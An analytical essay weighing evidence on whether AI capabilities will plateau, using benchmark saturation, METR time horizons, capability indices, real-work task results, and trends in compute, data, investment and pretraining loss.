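SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly how far the gap could vary by chance. When the gap is small compared with SE, S is close to 1 and the top five models are practically tied. On a test with 10,000 questions, scores of 90% and 88% give an S of 0.82, which counts as high saturation, while scores of 90% and 80% give 0.02.

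By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. A benchmark's age and scale strongly predicted saturation, with older tests more often saturated. Tests put together by experts were saturated less often, although age also makes it harder to compare tests by how they were made. Keeping the questions private made little difference, which is surprising because models can memorize published answers. But only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to show whether privacy helps.

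The figure of nearly half depends heavily on one setting. To stop a few very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If every question on a 10,000-question test were counted, a gap between scores of 90% and 88% would be far too large to be due to chance, and the index would fall almost to zero. When they recalculated the index with full question counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. Because the order changed so little, the link with age should be more robust than the figure of nearly half.

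Stagnation, in which the top models are tied but well short of the maximum score, is the paper's more useful idea for judging a plateau. Five models that all score 29% or 30% on the 10,000-question test get an index of 0.98, higher than the index for the five models near 90%. The index alone therefore can't show whether models have mastered a test or are stuck on it. It also compares competing models at a single moment, so five companies improving at the same speed would look tied however fast they were improving.

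### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

Time horizons avoid part of this problem because hours of human work have no maximum. But in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were consistent with a plateau. They fitted a sigmoid (logistic) curve to the 15 models that had led the field in their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection, or midpoint, fell on June 6, 2025. METR had tried the same type of curve and found an inflection far in the future.

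Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in raw time, while METR fits its trend to logarithms. Suppose a curve gives one minute for an early model whose real horizon is two seconds. That estimate is 30 times too high, yet the squared error in minutes is less than 1. If the same curve misses a two-hour horizon by 10%, the squared error is 144. A fit in raw time therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. A fit in logarithms gives every model's proportional error the same weight, so it captures the long trend but could miss a recent bend.

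Ge and colleagues also tried three versions of a model that separates two kinds of ability. The square roots of their published errors show roughly how far each curve is from the data.

| Curve | Typical miss on the 15 models |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 5 minutes |
| Two abilities, each a sigmoid | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two abilities, flexible curves | 23 minutes |
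| Two abilities, each exponential | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has a much lower error than the other curves, but the comparison gave it advantages. It was the only curve chosen to minimize this particular error, and it has three adjustable numbers where METR's exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They say they want "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they still consider exponential growth plausible.

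Even so, the single sigmoid implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection. Of the 15 models, OpenAI's o3 came out in April and xAI's Grok 4 in July, on either side of the June 6 inflection. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gives METR's horizons for them as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. The ceiling is therefore between 3 hours 4 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes, and a five-minute error in the value at the inflection would move it by only ten minutes.

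AI had probably passed that ceiling before the paper appeared. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on December 19, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's horizon as about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. The best public models now reach 27 hours on METR's new tasks, more than seven times the ceiling.

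### The two-part model

The model with two sigmoids is harder to dismiss. It treats a time horizon as a product:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through problems step by step, which began in earnest with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because reasoning is useless without a good base model but greatly improves a good one. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its inflection point in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

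This model also implies a rough ceiling. By mid-2026 both parts have passed their inflections, so each factor has reached at least half its maximum and the horizon can at most quadruple from there. Extending METR's old trend, a doubling every seven months, from the mid-2025 models gives a horizon of about six hours in July 2026. The ceiling is therefore below 25 hours, and nearer 12 if base ability had almost levelled off by then. METR's figure of 27 hours is above both. But if human timings are off by as much as ErnestScribbler thinks possible, the true horizon could be about 12 hours, and the two-part model would not yet be ruled out.

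Ge and colleagues also prove a more general result about multiplying evenly spaced sigmoids. With three technologies, growth starts at the combined rate of all three, then falls to the rate of two, then one, and finally stops. The product looks roughly exponential for a long time, but each doubling takes longer than the last. METR's doubling times have instead become shorter, so if progress is a product of this kind, new technologies must have joined it since 2024. Ge and colleagues accept that further breakthroughs could keep growth exponential, but see no guarantee of them.

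### METR's trend in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. METR measured a slower pace for 2019 to early 2025, with horizons doubling every seven months, or growing a little more than threefold a year.

The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in human completion times than the horizons are. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times in METR's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put METR's figure between about 3.2 and 4.0 months. The horizons changed much more, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

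If METR's stronger testers attempted the harder tasks, they would have finished them faster than a typical professional. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks take, and true growth would be faster than it measured. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Estimates of the doubling time based on only two points from the trend can vary widely. The time horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, which implies a doubling time of nearly eight months and would be a marked slowdown. But the interval for the February estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the low end gives a doubling time of about four months, while starting from the high end would mean that horizons shrank. The tasks also changed between the two measurements. Showing that AI slowed in 2026 would require testing many models on the same tasks.

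In January METR expanded its task collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. A few weeks later Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks of that length at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Choices in the analysis also matter more as fewer tasks remain difficult for models. In March, METR (2026) found that fixing a single modelling mistake cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. Scores on an ordinary benchmark flatten when it saturates, whereas a time horizon estimate first becomes very uncertain, because when a model rarely fails there is little data on how long a task must be before it does.

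In January, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. After Opus 4.6, she decided this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her first forecast and far below her second, although the change of tasks makes this an imperfect test. On this evidence, progress has been much too fast to fit the single sigmoid, but slower than it looked in March.

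### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

A trend measured in doublings suggests that each doubling is an equal improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is. A task counts as difficult if only the strongest systems solve it, and a system counts as able if it solves difficult tasks. They could then compare each task's difficulty for AI with the time it takes a person.

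Among tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, though individual tasks vary a lot. Outside this range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. A system therefore needs much less improvement to get from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

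To check their curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted how the AI systems would do on them. Their estimates beat a METR-style logistic curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

The flat stretch means part of the climb in 2023 and 2024 was easier than it looks on METR's chart. It can't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best horizons were already above half an hour. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their ability scores, rescaled and plotted in place of hours, almost exactly matched METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR plots hours on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in ability and exponential gains in hours can describe the same progress.

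Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond METR's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Cotra suggests it might flatten again because a month-long software project can be split among several people, unlike an hour of debugging. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some systems might manage a larger project while others carried out its parts, and horizons could jump from weeks to years with little gain in ability. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

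Difficulty could also rise more steeply, as Byrnes's argument about continual learning implies it would on long projects that require building up new knowledge. Horizons might then stall for a year or two while ability kept rising, and the plateau on the chart would be partly due to the tasks.

### What a capabilities index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round saturation because harder tests take over as easier ones fill up. It models each score as

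score = σ(α · (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below, so they are three units apart. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a newer version with better-justified error margins.

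Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizons have curved sharply upward. Lewis, who argues that AI capability has no scale with equal units, thinks both show essentially the same trend on different scales. The size of a unit on the index depends on the formula, particularly its assumption that the same logistic shape fits every benchmark. Other shapes can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

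The tests also change with the models. Designers write benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and a test that every model or no model can do gets little use. If real progress slowed while new tests measured ever finer differences, the index could keep rising in a straight line unless its assumed shape was right. The index could also hide an acceleration if new tests covered ever wider ranges of ability.

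Hours of time horizon are no better as a unit of capability. If each hour always represented the same gain in ability, the seven hours gained between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in less than three months, would exceed all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about one and a quarter doublings, a small part of the total progress. We can't tell from the data which description is right, because that depends on what "more capable" means.

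This affects the evidence for acceleration as well as the evidence for a ceiling. METR's main finding at Anthropic, that the company's own index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, depends on a point near the top of the scale being worth the same as a point lower down. Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with those on OpenAI's internal work and his finding of a 41-fold gap at Google have a similar weakness. He estimates the benchmark horizons from index scores, so the conversion may account for part of each gap.

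### What "exponential" and "wall" can still mean

The claim that "AI is improving exponentially" has a definite meaning only if it names a quantity. For example, new measurements could prove wrong the claim that the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks doubles every 3.6 months. That claim is only about time horizons on certain tasks, and how much they matter for other work is a separate question.

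Lewis's argument is weaker against the idea of a wall, if a wall means a complete halt. Stretching or squeezing a scale changes the size of every gain except a gain of zero, so if new models stop beating old ones, progress is flat on any scale that keeps them in the right order. But a slowdown on one scale might disappear on another, so the plateau test counts skilled jobs instead.

Progress that has stopped accelerating has not necessarily levelled off, since scores can keep rising at a steady pace. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempted without outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

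Stagnation on hard tests would be much stronger evidence of a plateau. The best scores would have to stay at, say, 30% through several generations of models from several companies, and skilled people would have to be able to answer the questions that the models still get wrong. The tests would also need to cover more than software and mathematics, because progress could stop in one field and continue in others.

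## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work

Optimists and sceptics mostly agree that AI models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, but they disagree about how much those gains carry over to other work. When a new model can finish programming tasks twice as long as the last one could, it may also have become better at planning a study or advising a client, but nobody knows by how much.

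The plateau forecast depends more on how fast skill carries over than on whether it does. If other skilled work gets the full gains seen in software, only a year or two later, a ten-year plateau is very unlikely. If other work improves at a slower rate, it falls further behind every year. In that case, AI in 2036 could be proving theorems that few mathematicians can follow while law firms still have to supervise everything it drafts.

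### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in the course of their own work. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often agents finished without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these success rates:

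| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by the kind of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

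These two figures are hard to explain by ease of checking alone. Serving code is fairly easy to check, since an engineer can measure whether it runs faster and still produces the same output. Watching a training run takes some judgment about which oddities matter. Perhaps language models do badly on serving code because it belongs to a large private codebase with many interlocking parts, where Byrnes expects them to fail. The coding tasks may also have been longer.

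The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers told OpenAI the agents had poor research judgment and produced "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor. They still value agents that fail half the time. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

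Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by how long they take people. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. But Claude produced some of the ratings, and Epoch AI has found that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work.

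### Work that people have to grade

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November, but they saw progress. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the staff rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models can evidently clear this bar without designing a useful evaluation. In another of METR's judgment tasks, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

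On coding and optimization, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. So there is a gap between the two kinds of work, but models are improving at both. METR can't say how fast they are improving at judgment, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be expressed as a number. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on judgment tasks to remain hard to establish.

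*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to automate tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the background and choose its tools, as an employee would, and Epoch AI grades the result by the standard it applies to people. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the marks.

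*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models three weeks later. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. That last fault explains how work can score 82% and still be unacceptable, because a report that obscures its main finding fails even if all its figures are right.

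If the October and November tests are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in one release while OpenAI's didn't change. This is evidence against a fixed relationship between benchmark scores and performance on real work. But the study is small and covers only one research organization, whose work resembles the everyday work of AI companies.

The best evidence for carry-over comes from freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human graders decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic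 reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

No program can check whether an animation looks good, so the rise in scores on the index from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the idea that gains stay within coding and mathematics. However, developers know about the index and may train their models on similar projects, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the exam. A more important reservation is that a freelance brief usually includes the necessary files and a written account of what the client wants, whereas employees at Epoch AI have to work out much of this for themselves. Models do far better at the freelance projects than at Epoch's tasks, even though people grade both, so missing context may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of automatic grading.

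Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies the use of AI, describes this unevenness by calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the phrase and adds that for most everyday purposes the model is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5. But it succeeds twice as often on freelance projects, so many users could miss a large gain because they don't give it hard enough tasks.

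### What the mathematical proofs show

AI's most impressive achievements are the mathematical results of 2026, and both sides cite them. Alpöge guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A month earlier, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, another Claude model, used internally, found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, without human input. Much of theoretical computer science had rested on the assumption that no such method existed.

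A proof checker only accepts or rejects each step, so it can't supply ideas of this kind. There are also far too many possible proofs for a computer to find a good one by trying them all. The model has to generate promising directions, and the same model also writes prose and plans software. On this reading, the proofs are evidence of a general ability to reason that shows up first where people can recognize success.

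But checking helps twice, during training and again when someone uses the model. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

and Lean will pick it out from the failures. Suppose the same model has a 1% chance of drafting an excellent strategy for a merger. After 300 attempts it has probably produced one as well, but somebody has to find it among 299 worse ones, and the only sure test is to carry out the merger. The model would be equally skilled at both jobs and useful at only one of them.

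OpenAI's mathematics results show that errors can get through when proofs are checked less strictly. On October 6 the company released results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others, as The Rundown AI found from the revision history. Lean would have rejected a proof containing that error. Human mathematicians make sign errors too, and the withdrawals don't diminish the rest of the release, but they suggest that the formal proofs are reliable partly because Lean checks them.

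The proofs refute the claim that models can only repeat what people already know, at least in mathematics. But they are weak evidence about how well models do work that nobody can check, and most skilled jobs consist largely of such work.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam calculates his 33-fold gap at OpenAI and 41-fold gap at Google by starting with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He uses the relationship between that index and METR's time horizons to estimate the length of task the model should complete 80% of the time, then compares this estimate with the 80% horizon the company reports for the same model on the company's own work. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, he calculates ratios of 111 and 114.

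He also gets a larger ratio by extending the trend to the best models of September 1. This gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on Naam's 12-minute figure. METR's logistic curve becomes a straight line when the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), are plotted against the logarithm of task length. At the logarithmic midpoint of each task-length band, October's log-odds were −0.16 (2.8 hours) and −0.62 (5.7 hours), so they fell by 0.46 when task length doubled. The line through these points reaches zero, or 50% success, at 2.2 hours. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of 1.39, which means halving the task length three more times, to 16 minutes. This estimate rests on only two points,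 but it is close to Naam's.

The ratio of 133 is much less secure. It depends on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, but METR's own results imply only 4.5 to 6.8 hours for the best public models. That is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is consistent with Naam's lower figure but not his higher one.

The 33-fold gap is partly due to his choice of an 80% success rate. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's figures. The gap is wider at 80% because success on OpenAI's tasks depends less on their length. Agents fail some short tasks too, perhaps because the researcher left out something they needed.

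### The objections to his comparison

One of the three criticisms Naam's addendum answers is that the capabilities index is the wrong starting point for an estimate about software. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows why this could matter. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, so an estimate based on its overall score overstates its software ability by two points. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162 overall, so the error is about half the difference between two successive models and seems too small to account for a factor of 33.

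Another criticism is that Naam looks at OpenAI and Google when Anthropic may be far ahead. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which he calls irresponsible. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra on software benchmarks, by 167 to 164. But the 33-fold figure compares each model with its own predicted performance, so a rival's lead can't explain it. The criticism is stronger against the ratio of 133, which compares a trend for the best models from any company with the results of one company's staff.

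The criticism about impossible tasks is more serious. METR mostly uses tasks that a person has already completed, but researchers at OpenAI will sometimes ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to implement an idea that can't work. Those requests count as failures however good the agent is. If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible, the calculation above would give an 80% horizon of 33 minutes on the others, and Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 16. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would be 77 minutes and the ratio about 7. Data on how often a skilled colleague fails at the same requests would show which of these estimates is closest to the truth.

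As models improve, researchers who learn that agents can handle routine repairs will also start to give them vaguer and more ambitious work. If everyone delegated only tasks with about an even chance of success, the success rate would stay near 50% however fast the models improved. The success rate could also overstate improvement, since researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI warns that its figures mix changes in the models with changes in what researchers delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure capability alone.

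### The size of the gap and its trend

Even a large gap between METR's tasks and real work would produce a plateau only if it kept growing. If AI's time horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, it would be five doublings behind. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is a delay of 18 months.

Naam says it is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies. Repeating the rough calculation with OpenAI's March figures partly supports him.

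| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents' performance on real work is improving somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, but still very fast. At 80% success, it has hardly improved. If both trends continue, agents would complete month-long research tasks (160 working hours) half the time by the middle of 2029, but would not complete them 80% of the time until about 2041, after the plateau test ends in 2036. An employer who wants to hand over a whole job will care more about the 80% trend.

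That row is also more sensitive to small errors, because the 80% horizon lies well outside the two bands used to estimate it. If agents had completed 14% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the doubling time would be 8 months instead of 19. At 12%, the horizon would not have grown at all. Changes in how people delegate could also flatten the trend, since vaguer requests cause failures even on short tasks. We need better data on reliability, and the table is a poor basis for predicting month-long tasks in 2041.

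Earlier evidence mostly suggests that models perform worse on other work than on checkable tasks, but improve at a similar rate. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR should have led with the messier half of its tasks, which most resemble real work and on which no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. That is a fair complaint about the level of performance, but Kwa and colleagues had also looked for slower progress on the messier half and found no sign of it. A reader replied to Witkin by citing a July 2025 METR study of other kinds of work, in which horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but were growing at a similar rate.

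Witkin doubts that the trend in METR's time horizons is reliable if their level is wrong. METR's testers often worked outside their speciality. A very short task takes anyone about the same time, but an expert might finish a long one in a fraction of the time a newcomer needs. Correcting for this would reduce the time estimates for long tasks more than for short ones, so horizons would have grown more slowly than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler suspects a bias in the other direction, and neither has the data to show which bias is larger.

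All of this evidence about trends has the same weakness, which is that it comes from automatically scored tasks. Even the messier tasks in METR's original collection were scored this way, as were the screen-based ones, because METR could not otherwise have run them so many times. Among series graded by people, only the Remote Labor Index has clear starting and ending figures, and it rose very quickly.

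### A result that would decide the dispute

A convincing test would use a fixed set of real tasks, so that researchers' choices about what to delegate couldn't affect the result. Employers in several occupations would choose the tasks in advance and keep them private. A model would have to find the background information itself. The same employers would grade its work alongside work by their own staff, without knowing which was which, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. Epoch AI's tasks are the closest existing example, but they come from a single employer.

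Two years should be long enough to tell whether skill carries over. At the present pace, METR's software horizon will grow about a hundredfold by December 2028, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work. If that happens, and most of the AI work on Epoch's tasks and similar ones from other employers also meets the standard for employees, then skill carries over and the plateau forecast will be close to failing. If models can do a year of programming but still meet that standard on almost none of those tasks, the sceptics will have been right about generality, though they underestimated progress in software. The Remote Labor Index will be less useful because its briefs leave out finding out what the client needs, and models, already at 41%, could saturate it well before 2028.

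If progress in software stalls first, the comparison will settle nothing, because there will be few new gains to carry over.

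## Whether computing power, data and money can keep growing

Progress in software could stall if AI companies can no longer pay for it. They have improved their models with inputs that grew far faster than the rest of the economy, and no input can do that forever. In November, Stanford's AI100 panel of twelve experts endorsed a version of this argument. They credit the main advances of the past five years to scaling, the use of ever more compute and data. According to Constantin, they now think new high-quality data is running short and compute for leading models costs too much. They still expect gains from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning, and they don't forecast a plateau.

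Growth in computing power, data and money will almost certainly slow at some point in the next ten years. How much that matters depends on how much growth slows and how closely AI capability depends on these inputs.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance or a lull between chip generations. The largest data centers have grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest one at any given time has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a little over threefold a year.

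Larger investments also take longer to turn into working chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company investing less than $1 billion in compute can buy its chips within about six months. At around $3 billion, it has to wait one or two years for a new data center. At around $300 billion, somebody has to build a new chip factory, which takes four or five years. Investors then have to predict demand that far ahead, which is likely to make them more cautious.

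Electricity sets a firmer limit. In January the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July the total was in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

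Suppose AI uses 20 gigawatts today, compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year. Power use would then grow about 1.8-fold a year. After ten years it would reach 6,600 gigawatts, nearly twice the roughly 3,500 gigawatts the world now generates on average, so compute can't keep growing at its present pace until 2036. But if companies replaced old chips with new ones, the same efficiency gains would let compute grow 1.4-fold a year with no extra electricity.

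Local opposition could make the limit take effect sooner. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Developers can take a rejected project to another county or country, so these votes probably delay construction and raise its cost more than they prevent it. That would change if whole states or countries also rejected data centers.

### Training data

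The AI100 panel's worry about data is understandable, since leading models already train on nearly all the public text on the internet. But developers can get more out of the text they have. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), co-written by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, tested how much this has helped. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of only 3.7. The newer collections came from broader searches of the web and from better ways of extracting and filtering text.

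This is good evidence that data quality can make up for quantity, at least in small models. It is weak evidence about scarcity, because the largest of these training runs used 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of the compute in a very large modern run. By a common rule of thumb, a run that small needs about six billion tokens. The public internet has trillions, so good text could not run short at that size.

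Developers can also pay experts to write new material, have models generate it, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. These methods work best where the output is easy to check, so a shortage of text would probably widen the gap between AI's ability in mathematics or software and its ability in other skilled work.

### Money

Large technology companies paid for most of the early expansion out of their own earnings. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding, which would make them more dependent on investors' confidence.

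AI developers have made even larger commitments relative to their size. The securities filing that Fortune described in November lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments by Anthropic, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The payments are spread over years, and the company made these commitments expecting to grow enough to cover them.

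Money is the input most likely to fail suddenly. According to the AI100 panel, investment in chips and data centers has outgrown earlier booms, and Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the American stock market in 2025.

### What pretraining loss measures

A direct way to see whether scaling has reached its limits is to look at how well models do at the task they are pretrained on, which is predicting the next token. Pretraining loss is the average error on that task:

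loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is also called log-perplexity. If a model gives probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to the correct tokens at three successive points, its errors are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and its loss is their average, 1.03. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

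AI companies used to keep these figures secret, so when Sutskever told Reuters in late 2024 that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, outsiders could not check. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied at the time that pretraining is only one part of AI development, but did not dispute that the gains from it might have slowed.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, gives OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5. They suggest that Sutskever was right about those years, at least at OpenAI. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and GPT-5.2 was little better almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The loss then dropped to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with an unreleased model from November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting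 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

The size of that acceleration is uncertain. OpenAI measured the losses on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests that the drop may have been a one-time catch-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in 2026 it may have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used chips that had piled up before it could make good use of them.

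*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, reports Anthropic's loss figures, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists them model by model. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting unreleased models, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell 2.4 times as fast in the later period. This makes it less likely that the acceleration at OpenAI is purely an artefact, but it also makes a lasting sevenfold acceleration hard to believe.

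The next few months should help to decide between these explanations. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI would lower its loss from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the 2026 pace, or in almost a year and a half at the earlier pace.

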